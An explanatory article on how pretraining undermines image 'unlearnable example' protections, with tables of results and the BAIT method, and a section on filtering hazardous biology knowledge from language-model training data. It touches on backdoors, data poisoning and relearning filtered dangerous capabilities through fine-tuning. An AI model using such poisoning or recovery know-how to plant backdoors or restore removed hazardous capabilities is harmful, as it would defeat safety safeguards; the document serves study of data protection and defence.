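# Why data protections fail against pretrained models, and what that means for filtering hazardous knowledge

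## What data-level protections are and what pretraining gives a model

Data-level protection is an attempt to control what a machine learning model learns by altering, removing or adding training data, without changing the model or its training procedure. Artists and social media users can apply it to their pictures to make them less useful to companies that collect images from the web. AI developers can apply it to their own training data, for example to keep a language model from learning how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Much of the research on protecting images tested the methods on models trained from scratch. In practice, developers commonly start from a model that has already been trained, and this can determine whether a protection works.

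*When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the starting point matters. It tests a faint noise meant to make training pictures useless, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network with 18 layers, started from random weights and trained on the noisy pictures. It then classified 16% of new, unaltered pictures correctly, where guessing gives 10%. The same type of network reached 62% when it had first learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The ImageNet-trained network reached 84% when the training pictures had no noise, so the noise lowered its accuracy by 22 points, but the noisy pictures were still far from useless.

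The 16% figure and those for three other networks match, to the second decimal, the figures in *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021), which introduced this noise. Li and colleagues probably took them from that paper. If so, the networks being compared were trained in separate experiments, with the same kind of noise but not on the same files. That difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 points.

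### Where training starts

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in them. Training runs examples through the network and changes the weights a little each time to reduce its errors. Training from scratch begins with random weights. Pretraining is a first round of training on a large, varied dataset, and fine-tuning is further training of the resulting model on a smaller dataset. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining a general-purpose model takes weeks or months and covers billions or trillions of examples. Someone who wants a model for X-ray images can then fine-tune the pretrained model on X-rays and avoid most of that work.

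Fine-tuning can adjust every weight, as in the experiment above, or keep some layers frozen at their pretrained values. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares several such arrangements and treats them as the realistic case, on the grounds that people who train on pictures without permission typically load pretrained weights. Direct evidence about such people is hard to find, but fine-tuning is well documented as a general practice. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, traces large family trees of models fine-tuned from other models. A protection that works only against training from scratch therefore fails to cover a very common practice.

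### Representations, and why few examples can be enough

Pretraining gives a network a representation, a set of internal features it computes from any input. In an image network, the first layers might detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into more complex patterns such as faces. The network learns these features because they reduce its errors during training. Many are useful well beyond the original task, since edges, fur and wheels appear in most collections of photographs.

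This is why a pretrained model can learn a new task from few examples. A network that starts from scratch has to learn both useful features and a rule for turning them into labels, while a pretrained network mainly needs the rule. In a ResNet-18, about 11 million weights compute the features, and the last layer, which turns 512 features into scores for ten classes, has 5,130 weights.

The idea is decades old. In experiments described in *Learning Internal Representations* (1995), networks learned 14 related functions twice, once with a ready-made representation and once without, and did far better with it from the same number of examples. That was a best case, because the researcher already knew the representation to be perfect for those functions. Tripuraneni and Jordan (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, later proved a more general version. They write each task as f ∘ h. The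 representation h, which all tasks share, turns an input into features, and a function f, different for each task, turns the features into an answer. C(H) and C(F) measure how rich the families are from which h and f come. Then:

- Learning the representation from t different tasks takes a number of examples that grows with C(H) + t·C(F).
- Learning one more task, given an accurate estimate of h, takes a number that grows only with C(F).

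For a deep network, C(H) is usually by far the larger term, and it no longer adds to what the new task requires. The theorem assumes that the earlier tasks are diverse enough to reveal a good h. It also assumes that the learner keeps h fixed, whereas full fine-tuning changes both h and f. It therefore explains where the reduction comes from but doesn't predict its size for any particular network.

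Pretraining can greatly reduce the number of labeled images a classifier needs. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a large pretrained network on 100 CIFAR-10 images, ten per class, and it reached 97.0% accuracy, compared with 99.4% when fine-tuned on the full training set.

All this depends on how well the old data match the new task. *Sample Complexity of Transfer Learning* (2026) summarizes recent theory as showing that earlier data reduce the need for labelled examples when they recover features that the new task can reuse. Training on photographs would presumably do little for a model of genome sequences. Researchers often speak of a model's "prior", loosely meaning what its earlier training disposes it to learn from new data, rather than a probability distribution.

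### Perturbations, size limits and surrogate models

The noise in the opening example is a perturbation, a small change to a data point that people should barely notice. Each pixel in a digital colour picture has three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. The usual size limit is 8/255, which means the protector may raise or lower each number by at most 8. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of at most about 3% of the full range. The protected picture is x′ = x + δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where x is the original, δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any number, with the numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues took the limit from earlier research, which regards noise of this size as imperceptible, but this is a convention that nobody checks for each picture.

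The limit applies to each number separately, so the protector may change all of them at once. A CIFAR-10 picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. The first layer of a network computes weighted sums over small patches of these numbers. If every change in a patch pushes the sum in the same direction, the changes can add up to a strong signal for the network, even though the pattern is too faint for a person to see.

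The protector needs a network to calculate a good pattern. The owner of a photograph does not know what model some company will train next year, so they use a stand-in, called the surrogate model, and hope the effect carries over. Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 as their surrogate and then tried the noise on four types of network. This tests whether the noise carries over to other architectures, but not whether it carries over to a network with a different training history.

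*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) formalises data protection as a problem with two levels. On the inner level, a trainer fits a model to the protected data and obtains the weights θ′ that minimise its error on that data. On the outer level, the protector chooses the perturbation, within a size limit, that makes the model with weights θ′ perform worst on clean test data. This formulation doesn't specify the weights from which training starts. Many settings of the weights can fit the same training data, and the starting point affects which of them training reaches. A protector who solves the inner level from random weights has therefore prepared for a trainer who also starts from random weights.

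Protection is also difficult because the protector controls a picture only until its release, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protections for visual content. Afterwards the trainer can compress or resize the picture, try to clean it, or choose another network, and the protector cannot respond.

### Disguising, removing and falsifying

A data owner and an AI developer want different things from data-level protection. The owner wants to prevent models from learning from their data without permission. In the setting Huang and colleagues study, the owner controls only their own share of the training data, cannot influence training, and cannot change the pictures after releasing them. The pictures must also remain usable, for example as profile photos. The protection therefore leaves the information in the file, where people can see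 it, and uses a perturbation to make it hard for a model to learn. The perturbation typically adds a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the data the model is later used on.

The developer trains the model itself and can decide what goes into the whole dataset. It wants a model that lacks knowledge of one hazardous subject but is otherwise as capable as before. The usual method is data filtering, which removes documents, passages or sequences on that subject before training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives virology papers as an example of material that might make a model more helpful with harmful biology. The case for acting this early is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can download and fine-tune the weights and the developer cannot recall them. The hope, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026)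 states it, is that a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested that hope by filtering biology texts out of language models' training data.

A developer can also falsify, by training the model on documents that state wrong facts about the hazardous subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried this too. Falsification may make the correct facts harder to teach later than removal does, because the model must first unlearn the wrong ones. But it requires the developer to write many convincing falsehoods.

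### Two meanings of "poisoning defence"

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the resulting model works badly or misbehaves. The phrase "poisoning defence" can refer to data owners poisoning their own pictures or texts so that a model trained on them without permission fails, or to trainers defending their models against poison that someone else has added to the data. The first is more clearly called protective poisoning. One example of the poison trainers defend against is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an otherwise normal model produce an output the attacker chose.

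The techniques overlap so much that intent is often the main difference. The survey of unlearnable data distinguishes it from availability poisoning, which lowers a model's overall performance, by saying that the first is meant to protect data and the second to sabotage the model. Zhang and colleagues call the person who adds the noise the protector and the operator of the unwanted system the adversary, which reverses the usual roles in security research. A finding that pretrained models resist a certain kind of noise is therefore bad for a photographer who relies on it for protection, but good for a trainer who worries about sabotage.

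The sections on unlearnable images, noise against pretrained models, cloaked faces and protected artwork are about protective poisoning. The section on junk and poisoned text also covers the trainer's perspective. Filtering involves no poison, whether it is used for language, genome or protein models. False facts are an odd case because the developer poisons its own model and wants the poison to work.

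### When prior learning makes up for the protection

Prior learning can sometimes make up for what the protector disguised, removed or falsified. A disguised picture, for example, still contains everything the trainer wants. The disguise works only while the model learns from the noise instead of the content, and a network that already computes features for ears and wheels can learn from the content more easily.

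Removal is harder for the trainer to overcome, because better features cannot extract a procedure that no document in the data describes. Developers also usually filter before pretraining, so the model's prior comes only from the data the filter left in. Related science in that data may still let the model work out part of the missing subject. It may also produce a representation so good that a later user can teach the model the rest from few examples. The same property that lets a hospital fine-tune a model with little data would then let an attacker do so. How much data the attacker needs depends, in the terms of Tripuraneni and Jordan, on how much of h the permitted data already supply. Filtering also does not stop a user from giving the model the missing document at the time of use.

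True statements that the developer missed can weaken the effect of false facts, and so can general knowledge that is inconsistent with those facts. A model with extensive knowledge of chemistry might be less likely to learn a false claim about one reaction than a model with none, but it might just as easily learn the claim as an exception.

Theory does not settle how far this goes in practice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as open questions whether and when models can learn dangerous capabilities from innocuous data, how much data that takes, and how the answer changes with scale.

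## Images made unlearnable, and what happens when the model is pretrained

Huang and colleagues called their noise error-minimising noise (EMN) because it lowers the error a network makes during training. A network learns from its errors, so if the noise removes them early enough, the network stops learning before it has picked up much about the content of the pictures.

### How error-minimising noise works

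*To See is Not to Learn* (2026), a paper on protecting images from large vision-language models, writes the protector's problem as

minθ E [ minδ ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where f is the surrogate model with weights θ, x is a picture with label y, δ is the noise, ε is the size limit and E is the average over the training set. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Both minimisations push it down. The two-level problem in the previous section was different, because there the protector looked for the noise that does the most damage on clean test pictures. Test pictures do not appear in the min-min formula at all, so poor performance on them is a side effect that the protector hopes for. The advantage is that the problem becomes much easier. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, note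 that ordinary gradient descent, applied to the weights and the noise in turn, can solve it.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the surrogate for a few steps on the pictures with their current noise.
2. Hold the surrogate's weights still and move the noise a little in the direction that lowers the loss: δ ← clip(δ − α·sign(∇δ ℓ)). Here α is the step size, and the clipping brings any value beyond ±8/255 back to that limit.
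3. Return to step 1, and stop once the surrogate classifies nearly all the noisy pictures correctly.

Step 1 has to be short because a surrogate that trained for a long time would learn to recognise the pictures themselves. The loss would then be low even without the noise, and step 2 could barely lower it further.

When someone later trains a new network on the finished pictures, the noise is the easiest thing to learn. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. Training corrects the network's score for that label in proportion to 1 − p. When the network is guessing among ten classes, p is 0.1 and 1 − p is 0.9. Once it has learned to read the noise, p might be 0.999, and 1 − p falls to 0.001. Ears and wheels would also help predict the label, but the correction is now too small for the network to learn much about them.

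*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) describes two ways a training example can be unlearnable. The weights can move in a direction that leaves the loss unchanged, or they can move so little that the loss barely changes. EMN works mainly in the second way.

The protector can add the same noise pattern to every picture in a class (class-wise noise) or compute a separate pattern for each picture. The 16% accuracy given earlier for training from scratch is for class-wise noise. With separate patterns, the ResNet-18 in Huang and colleagues' experiments reached 19.9%, compared with 94.8% without noise.

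### Shortcuts

EMN is one of several methods that seem to work by adding a shortcut. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) found that the noise from the leading methods of the time was linearly separable, meaning a weighted sum of the noise values is enough to tell the classes apart. It also found that artificial noise with this property, made without imitating any existing method, was enough to stop networks from generalising.

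In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) repeated the first test on more kinds of noise. A linear model trained on EMN patterns alone, with the pictures subtracted, classified 100% of them correctly. The same kind of model classified only 54% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The patterns are therefore much simpler than the pictures, which helps explain why a network learns them first.

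Autoregressive noise is an exception. A rule computes each value from its neighbours, without a surrogate model. A linear model classified only 40% of these patterns correctly, yet the noise still held a ResNet-18 to about 14% accuracy. A small two-layer convolutional network can separate the patterns, so the shortcut has to be simple for the kind of network being trained, not necessarily for a linear model.

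### A toy example

A linear model with two inputs shows how a shortcut can crowd out real content. This is an illustration and does not describe any of the networks in this section. Let the label y be +1 or −1. Each training picture consists of a semantic feature of strength a, such as the shape of an ear, and a shortcut of strength b, so the input is y·(a, b). The model multiplies the two inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. It fits the training data perfectly if

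a·w₁ + b·w₂ = 1

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the pair with the smallest norm, because every update is a multiple of (a, b):

w = (a, b) / (a² + b²)

A clean test picture has no shortcut, so its input is y·(a, 0) and the model's output is y·a²/(a² + b²). The output is about 0.04 times the label when a = 0.2 and b = 1, and about 0.96 times the label when a = 1 and b = 0.2.

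An output of 0.04 still has the right sign, so classifying by sign alone would produce no mistakes if pictures didn't vary. But real pictures do vary. If that variation adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the output, the first model classifies only about 58% of clean pictures correctly, while the second gets practically all of them right.

Pretraining can raise a, since a pretrained network may already have a feature that responds strongly to ears. If a rises from 0.2 to 1 while b stays at 1, the output is 0.5. Only the ratio of a to b matters, so weakening the shortcut by lowering b from 1 to 0.2, with a still at 0.2, would give the same output.

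The toy model leaves out most of what happens in a deep network. Its two features are fixed, whereas full fine-tuning changes the features and can make the network more sensitive to the noise as training goes on. Its weights start at zero, so only a and b represent the effect of pretraining. It also has a single semantic feature that predicts the label perfectly, and no real photograph has such a feature.

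### How much protection remains after pretraining

Li and colleagues tested six methods on networks pretrained on ImageNet, with every layer free to change during fine-tuning. Besides EMN, they used:

- TUE (transferable unlearnable examples), which aims for noise that works in more than one training setting.
- REM (robust error-minimising noise), which *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced to withstand trainers who add perturbations of their own.
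- LSP (linearly separable perturbations), which are artificial patterns of the kind described above.
- GUE (game unlearnable examples), which treats protection as a game between protector and trainer.
- 14A, a noise generator that uses CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and captions.

The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18. Lower numbers mean better protection.

| Noise | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, pretrained | SVHN, pretrained |
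|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.1 | 55.7 | 91.0 |
| EMN | 16.4 | 61.8 | 55.5 | 37.6 |
| TUE | 10.7 | 82.7 | 55.2 | 41.2 |
| REM | 15.2 | 74.5 | 55.2 | 76.5 |
| LSP | 13.5 | 54.2 | 37.0 | 38.9 |
| GUE | 13.3 | 23.2 | 54.1 | 39.7 |
| 14A | 41.3 | 65.7 | 33.7 | 81.5 |

On CIFAR-10, four of the six methods lost more than 40 points of protection. Results on the other two datasets were uneven. EMN failed on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where accuracy was only 0.2 points below that of clean training. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, EMN still kept accuracy 53 points below clean training.

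One plausible reason is that ImageNet, like the two CIFAR datasets, contains many images of animals, vehicles and household objects but few of digits. The pretrained network would then have fewer useful features for SVHN and would depend more on the shortcut. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since REM and 14A protected the digits worse than they protected CIFAR-10.

The choice of network also matters. EMN failed on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, but it cut the accuracy of VGG-11, an older and simpler design, from 63.6% to 38.1%. GUE appears strongest of the six on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, where accuracy was 23%, but accuracy was 71.4% with a ResNet-50, a deeper version of the same design. Mild JPEG compression, at quality 90, also raised the ResNet-18's accuracy to 61%. A photographer could not rely on any of these numbers without knowing which network the trainer will use and how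 the trainer will process the files.

In all these tests, every training picture carries noise. In practice a trainer will often have some clean pictures as well, and a good protection should ensure that adding the noisy ones doesn't help. Li and colleagues tested this too. A pretrained ResNet-18 fine-tuned on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 reached 67.6% accuracy. The network clearly learned something useful from the noisy pictures, because adding the other nine tenths with noise raised accuracy to 74.5% with GUE, 77.3% with EMN, and 83.0% with TUE, which is nearly as high as with an entirely clean dataset.

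### What the pretrained layers contribute

Li and colleagues argue that learning to predict the label from the picture's content competes with learning to predict it from the noise, and that the protections fail because pretraining gives the model a head start on the content. Three experiments with CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 support this explanation.

The first experiment gradually replaced the four main blocks of layers in a pretrained ResNet-18 with randomly initialised ones until nothing pretrained was left. As more blocks were replaced, accuracy after training on noisy pictures fell steadily, so the protection returned. This is good evidence that the pretrained weights themselves made the protection fail, because the architecture stayed the same throughout.

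In the second experiment, Li and colleagues measured how far the weights moved during training by adding up the size of the change in each epoch, or pass through the training data. When a network was trained from scratch, its weights moved very little on EMN pictures, as the theory of vanishing corrections predicts. A pretrained network's weights moved about as much on EMN pictures as on clean ones.

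The third experiment tracked accuracy over time to check what the networks were learning, since a network that moves could be moving towards the noise. In the pretrained network, accuracy on the noisy training pictures and on clean test pictures rose together. A network learning only the noise would have improved only on the training pictures, as the network trained from scratch did.

If this account is right, the choice of pretraining data should affect accuracy, and mostly it does. On CIFAR-10 pictures with EMN noise, accuracy was 62% after pretraining on ImageNet, 49% after CIFAR-100 and 28% after SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. This order fits the idea that features help more when they come from similar pictures. But on CIFAR-100 pictures with EMN noise, a network pretrained on SVHN reached 63%, while one pretrained on CIFAR-10 reached only 34%. This result does not fit, because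 house numbers should be the worse preparation for photographs of animals and furniture. Li and colleagues do not discuss it or report clean accuracies for these networks, which might help to explain it.

Vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate, resisted the noise even better. With noise made on a ResNet-18, pretrained transformers kept more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under TUE and more than 80% on CIFAR-100 under GUE. Li and colleagues credit richer priors, but the architecture may be part of the reason. The noise came from a convolutional network, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a transformer trained from scratch learned useful features from every kind of noisy data they tried, while convolutional networks often did not. Comparing the same transformer with and without pretraining would separate the two causes. *The Pen is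 Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) suggests that large vision-language models may be more resilient still, because of their extensive training and larger capacity.

### Freezing the early layers

Wang and colleagues studied training with part of a pretrained network frozen. They also used a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, and tried ten combinations of frozen blocks. The table compares three of them with training from scratch, again as clean test accuracy in per cent. NTGA is noise derived from a mathematical theory of very wide networks, and SHR combines artificial noise with training for robustness.

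| Noise | From scratch | Block 4 frozen | Block 1 frozen | Blocks 1 and 2 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 94.1 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| EMN | 18.5 | 42.3 | 55.5 | 64.9 |
| Autoregressive | 13.9 | 14.3 | 33.6 | 79.3 |
| NTGA | 11.8 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 67.1 |
| REM | 17.3 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 45.8 |
| SHR | 12.1 | 14.7 | 30.5 | 43.2 |

Every protection method was weakest when the trainer froze the first two blocks. The contrast was clearest for autoregressive noise, which failed badly in that case but protected the images almost perfectly when the trainer froze the last block. Some protection remained even with the first two blocks frozen, since the network still scored about 26 points lower with EMN than with clean images.

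Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in a smaller experiment. Freezing the first or second block raised accuracy for several kinds of noise, and freezing the third or fourth lowered it.

Wang and colleagues call their explanation semantic filtering. Early layers trained on natural photographs respond to the patterns found in those photographs and weaken most others, including the noise. If the trainer freezes these layers, the noise cannot change them, and the later layers receive a fairly clean signal. In the toy example, freezing the early layers corresponds to making b smaller.

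They support this with three measurements. The first is the cosine similarity between a layer's features for a clean picture and for the same picture with noise, where 1 means the two sets of features point in the same direction. It stayed above 0.98 in the first two blocks of the frozen network but fell with depth in a network trained from scratch.

The value 0.98 is weaker evidence than it seems, because noise of at most 8/255 changes a typical picture so little that the raw pixel values with and without noise already have a similarity above 0.99. The contrast with the other network is more informative, but that network had learned to respond to the noise by training on it, while the frozen layers had not been trained on it. A network whose early layers had been trained from scratch on clean pictures would have been a better comparison.

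The second measurement, the perturbation transfer rate, shows how large the disturbance is relative to the features themselves:

PTR = ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖Φ(x)‖

Φ(x) stands for the features at a given depth. A PTR of 0.1 means the noise changes the features by a tenth of their size. The PTR rose from layer to layer in the network trained from scratch, so each stage amplified the noise, but it was low at every layer of the frozen network. This is more direct evidence for the account because the PTR measures the noise's effect throughout the network, although the evidence comes from the same two networks.

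The third measurement concerns frequency, or how quickly brightness changes across a picture. A clear sky has mostly low frequencies, and gravel has many high ones. Wang and colleagues compared the power of the noise, Pδ(f), with that of clean pictures, Px(f), at each frequency f, using R(f) = log₂(Pδ(f)/Px(f)). R rises by 1 when the noise's power doubles relative to the picture's. Natural photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, while the noise was relatively strong at middle and high ones. A small perturbation δ changes a layer's features by approximately ∇Φ(x)·δ, the layer's sensitivity multiplied by the noise. This change is small if the layer is sensitive mainly to low frequencies and the noise lies mainly at other frequencies.

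Wang and colleagues tested this idea further by strengthening the filter. During pretraining, they attached small classifiers to the early layers, which forced those layers to produce features useful for recognising objects. As the weight on these classifiers, λ, rose from 1 to 7, accuracy rose from 66% to 81% on EMN pictures and from 69% to 77% on NTGA pictures, as semantic filtering predicts. However, early layers that are better at recognising objects also strengthen the semantic route that Li and colleagues emphasise, so the result supports both explanations.

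The two explanations are compatible, and neither rules out small noise affecting a pretrained network. Li and colleagues designed BAIT, and Wang and colleagues designed SSC, to produce noise that works on such networks. Both did considerably better than the older methods within the same limit of 8/255, so the older methods are weak because of the patterns in their noise and not simply because the noise is small.

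### Is a pretrained start enough?

The two papers give different impressions of whether a trainer has to freeze pretrained weights to overcome the protection. Li and colleagues froze nothing in their main experiments, and most of the protection still failed. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to loading pretrained weights and freezing them, especially in the early layers.

Wang and colleagues probably never tested full fine-tuning, which makes their results hard to compare. Their table of frozen layers has a column for a network with no frozen layers, where EMN gives 18.47%, but all five noise figures in that column are identical to those they report elsewhere for training from scratch. Their closest test to full fine-tuning froze only the last block, so the early blocks started from pretrained weights but were free to change. The results depended heavily on the method. Accuracy with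 EMN rose to 42%, whereas autoregressive noise and SHR worked almost as well as they did against a network trained from scratch.

Lu and colleagues had already compared all three arrangements for EMN in 2024. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet pictures without labels, and the protector knew the pretrained weights. On noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy was 18.9% from random weights, 66.1% from pretrained weights with all layers trained, and 85.2% with the pretrained layers frozen and only a new final layer trained. Clean accuracy was between 93% and 95% in each case. They took the 18.9% from Huang and colleagues, who used smaller versions of the pictures, so the comparison between random and pretrained weights is not perfectly controlled, but the 47-point gap is too large for picture size alone to explain.

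For EMN, starting from a pretrained model is enough to undo much of the protection, and freezing layers undoes most of the rest. For autoregressive noise and SHR, the results of Wang and colleagues suggest that freezing the early layers may be necessary. Li and colleagues did not test either method, so whether it is necessary remains an open question.

The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues used 0.001. Wang and colleagues mention only a standard schedule over 100 epochs. If they used 0.1, a common rate for training from scratch and the one Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used, each step would have been about a hundred times larger for the same gradient. Steps that large could overwrite the pretrained early layers before those layers helped much, while small steps would leave them nearly intact, much as freezing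 does.

Some evidence counts against this. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on clean CIFAR-10 images, its ImageNet accuracy dropped by 36 points after one epoch and by 55 points after 60 epochs. The network as a whole changed a great deal, though the early layers may have changed less than the later ones.

Their fine-tuned network also reached only 84% on clean images, about ten points below what Huang and colleagues achieved from scratch. A trainer who cared about the result would have adjusted the settings, and nobody knows how that would have affected the protection. Settling this would require fine-tuning one pretrained network on the same noisy files at several learning rates, with and without frozen layers, and none of the three papers reports such an experiment.

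### Useful features without pretraining

Some of these methods had weaknesses unrelated to pretraining. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on eleven unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10 and saved the weights after every epoch. They then froze the feature layers and trained a new final layer on 5,000 clean images, a tenth of the original training set. If the noise had prevented learning, the features should have been no better than those of a random network, which reached 36% accuracy under the same treatment.

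For six of the eleven datasets, they were better by ten points or more. The new final layer did best with adversarial poisoning, where it reached 70%. This method adds noise that raises the loss instead of lowering it, and the result may be so high because such noise contains features that networks use to recognise objects. Autoregressive noise gave 59%, but only with weights from early in training, before the noise spoiled what the network had learned about the pictures.

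In this test, EMN gave 40% with separate patterns for each picture and 34% with class-wise patterns, which is slightly worse than random features. So EMN does largely prevent a ResNet-18 trained from scratch from learning useful features. A pretrained model, however, already has useful features before it is trained on the noisy images.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the trainer would do, because the researchers picked the epoch with the highest test accuracy. The trainer also needs clean pictures. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) also found that a final layer trained on clean data can recover much of what several kinds of noise had hidden, but it argues that someone who collects protected pictures has no unprotected versions of them. That is true of those particular files, but the argument is less convincing for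 common subjects such as cats and cars, because anyone can find other pictures of them.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tested two ways of learning from the noisy pictures without any clean ones. The first was adversarial training, which EMN was already known to be vulnerable to. At each step, the trainer adds a perturbation that makes the picture harder to classify, which prevents the network from relying on faint patterns. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 25% to 86% for EMN with separate patterns, and from 14% to 84% for autoregressive noise. With slightly different training settings, accuracy reached 87% for REM, which was supposed to withstand adversarial training.

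The second method needs much less compute and relies on the noise being simple. The trainer fits a linear model to the noisy pictures to find the directions in pixel space that best predict the label, then removes those directions from every picture. CIFAR-10 has only ten such directions, one per class. An ordinary network trained from scratch on the resulting pictures reached 90% accuracy for class-wise EMN, up from 14%. It reached 65% for EMN with separate patterns, but the method did not help with autoregressive noise, which a linear model cannot find. Both methods also lower accuracy on pictures that never had any noise, by about seven points for adversarial training and four for the linear method, so a trainer who only suspects that the data are protected may lose accuracy unnecessarily.

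## Noise designed to mislead pretrained models

A protector can download pretrained weights as easily as a trainer can, so the natural response to the failures above is to design the noise against a pretrained network. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tried this, first by using a pretrained surrogate in existing methods and then by changing what the noise is optimised to do.

### Pretrained surrogates in older methods

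Li and colleagues rebuilt three methods, replacing the randomly initialised surrogate with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18. The table shows the clean test accuracy (%) of a pretrained ResNet-18 before and after this change.

| Noise | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMN | 61.8 → 59.8 | 55.5 → 45.2 | 37.6 → 32.3 |
| TUE | 82.7 → 82.7 | 55.2 → 55.3 | 41.2 → 47.7 |
| REM | 74.5 → 56.1 | 55.2 → 34.3 | 76.5 → 55.3 |

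REM improved by about 20 points on every dataset, but the network still learned a good deal. EMN gained only two points on CIFAR-10, and TUE gained nothing. EMN probably gained so little because its noise is optimized to lower the surrogate's error on correctly labelled pictures, and a pretrained surrogate soon makes few errors on them even without the noise.

Wang and colleagues had more success when the protector knew the trainer's exact starting weights. They tried ten ways of choosing which surrogate layers to train while making the noise. The best was to freeze the first layers and train the other three blocks. A trainer who started from the same weights and froze the first two blocks then reached only 28% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and between 10% and 14% with three other freezing arrangements. With the worst choice of surrogate layers, the trainer who froze the first two blocks reached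 80%.

But a protector rarely knows exactly which weights a trainer will start from. When the trainer started from different weights, including two other sets labelled ImageNet, accuracy rose to 45% or more. Wang and colleagues conclude that this "weight-aware" noise had overfitted to particular weights.

### How BAIT works

Li and colleagues changed the objective instead. Under EMN, the noise on a cat picture only has to raise the network's score for "cat", which is already high if the network is pretrained. Their method, BAIT (binding artificial perturbations to incorrect targets), requires the cat noise to make the network answer "cat" on a picture of a ship. The picture's content favors "ship", so the noise has to be strong enough to override it.

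The method has an outer and an inner objective:

minδ E [ ℓ(f(xᵢ + δⱼ; θ\*), j) ] with j ≠ i, where θ\* = argminθ E [ ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), i) ]

Here xᵢ is a picture from class i, and δⱼ is the noise pattern for class j. The inner objective, on the right, represents ordinary training on pictures that carry their own class's noise and their true labels. In the outer objective, the protector aims to make the trained network predict class j when δⱼ is added to a picture from another class. The protector uses these mismatched pairs only to compute the noise. In the finished dataset, pictures of cats carry cat noise and the label "cat".

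The toy model from the previous section shows what this demands. A picture from one class with the other class's noise has the input (−a, b), where a is the strength of the content and b that of the shortcut. The trained model's output is

(b² − a²) / (a² + b²)

This has the same sign as the noise only if b is larger than a. BAIT therefore looks for a pattern that the network responds to more strongly than it does to the content, although the size limit stays at 8/255.

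Solving the inner problem exactly would mean training a network to the end for every small change to the noise. BAIT takes a single training step instead, which researchers call one-step unrolling:

1. Copy the surrogate and train the copy for one step on noisy pictures with their true labels.
2. Put the noise of a wrong class on each picture, measure how far the copy is from answering with that class, and adjust the noise to bring it closer.
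3. Put the new noise on the pictures it belongs to, train the actual surrogate for one step with true labels, and start again.

The copy lets the protector evaluate the noise after the network has trained on the noisy pictures. A second network generates the noise by turning each picture into a pattern. BAIT averages these patterns within each class, so every picture of a cat, for example, gets the same noise.

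The wrong class changes during optimisation, from easy to hard. The first stage uses the wrong class that the surrogate scores highest, perhaps "dog" for a cat. The second stage picks wrong classes at random, and the third uses the class with the lowest score. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 23.7% with the first stage alone, 20.6% with two stages and 14.4% with all three. Each stage normally lasts 30 epochs, so some of this drop may come from longer optimisation.

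The new objective seems to matter more than the pretrained surrogate. When Li and colleagues ran BAIT with a randomly initialised surrogate, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 22.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 20.8% when BAIT used a pretrained surrogate and 45.2% when EMN used one.

### What BAIT achieved

BAIT limited the accuracy of networks that were pretrained on ImageNet and then fully fine-tuned. A ResNet-18 reached 14.4% on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Across four types of network, accuracy ranged from 14% to 22% on CIFAR-10 and from 21% to 28% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 results are far below the 56% to 64% that these networks reach on clean pictures, but well above the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes, so the networks still learned something.

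In those tests, the surrogate and the trainer's network were the same type. Li and colleagues also generated noise with a ResNet-18 and tested it on seven other pretrained architectures, including three kinds of vision transformer. BAIT protected the pictures better than the older methods in every case. It also worked on networks pretrained on other data, with CIFAR-10 accuracy at 21% after pretraining on CIFAR-100 and 10% after pretraining on SVHN.

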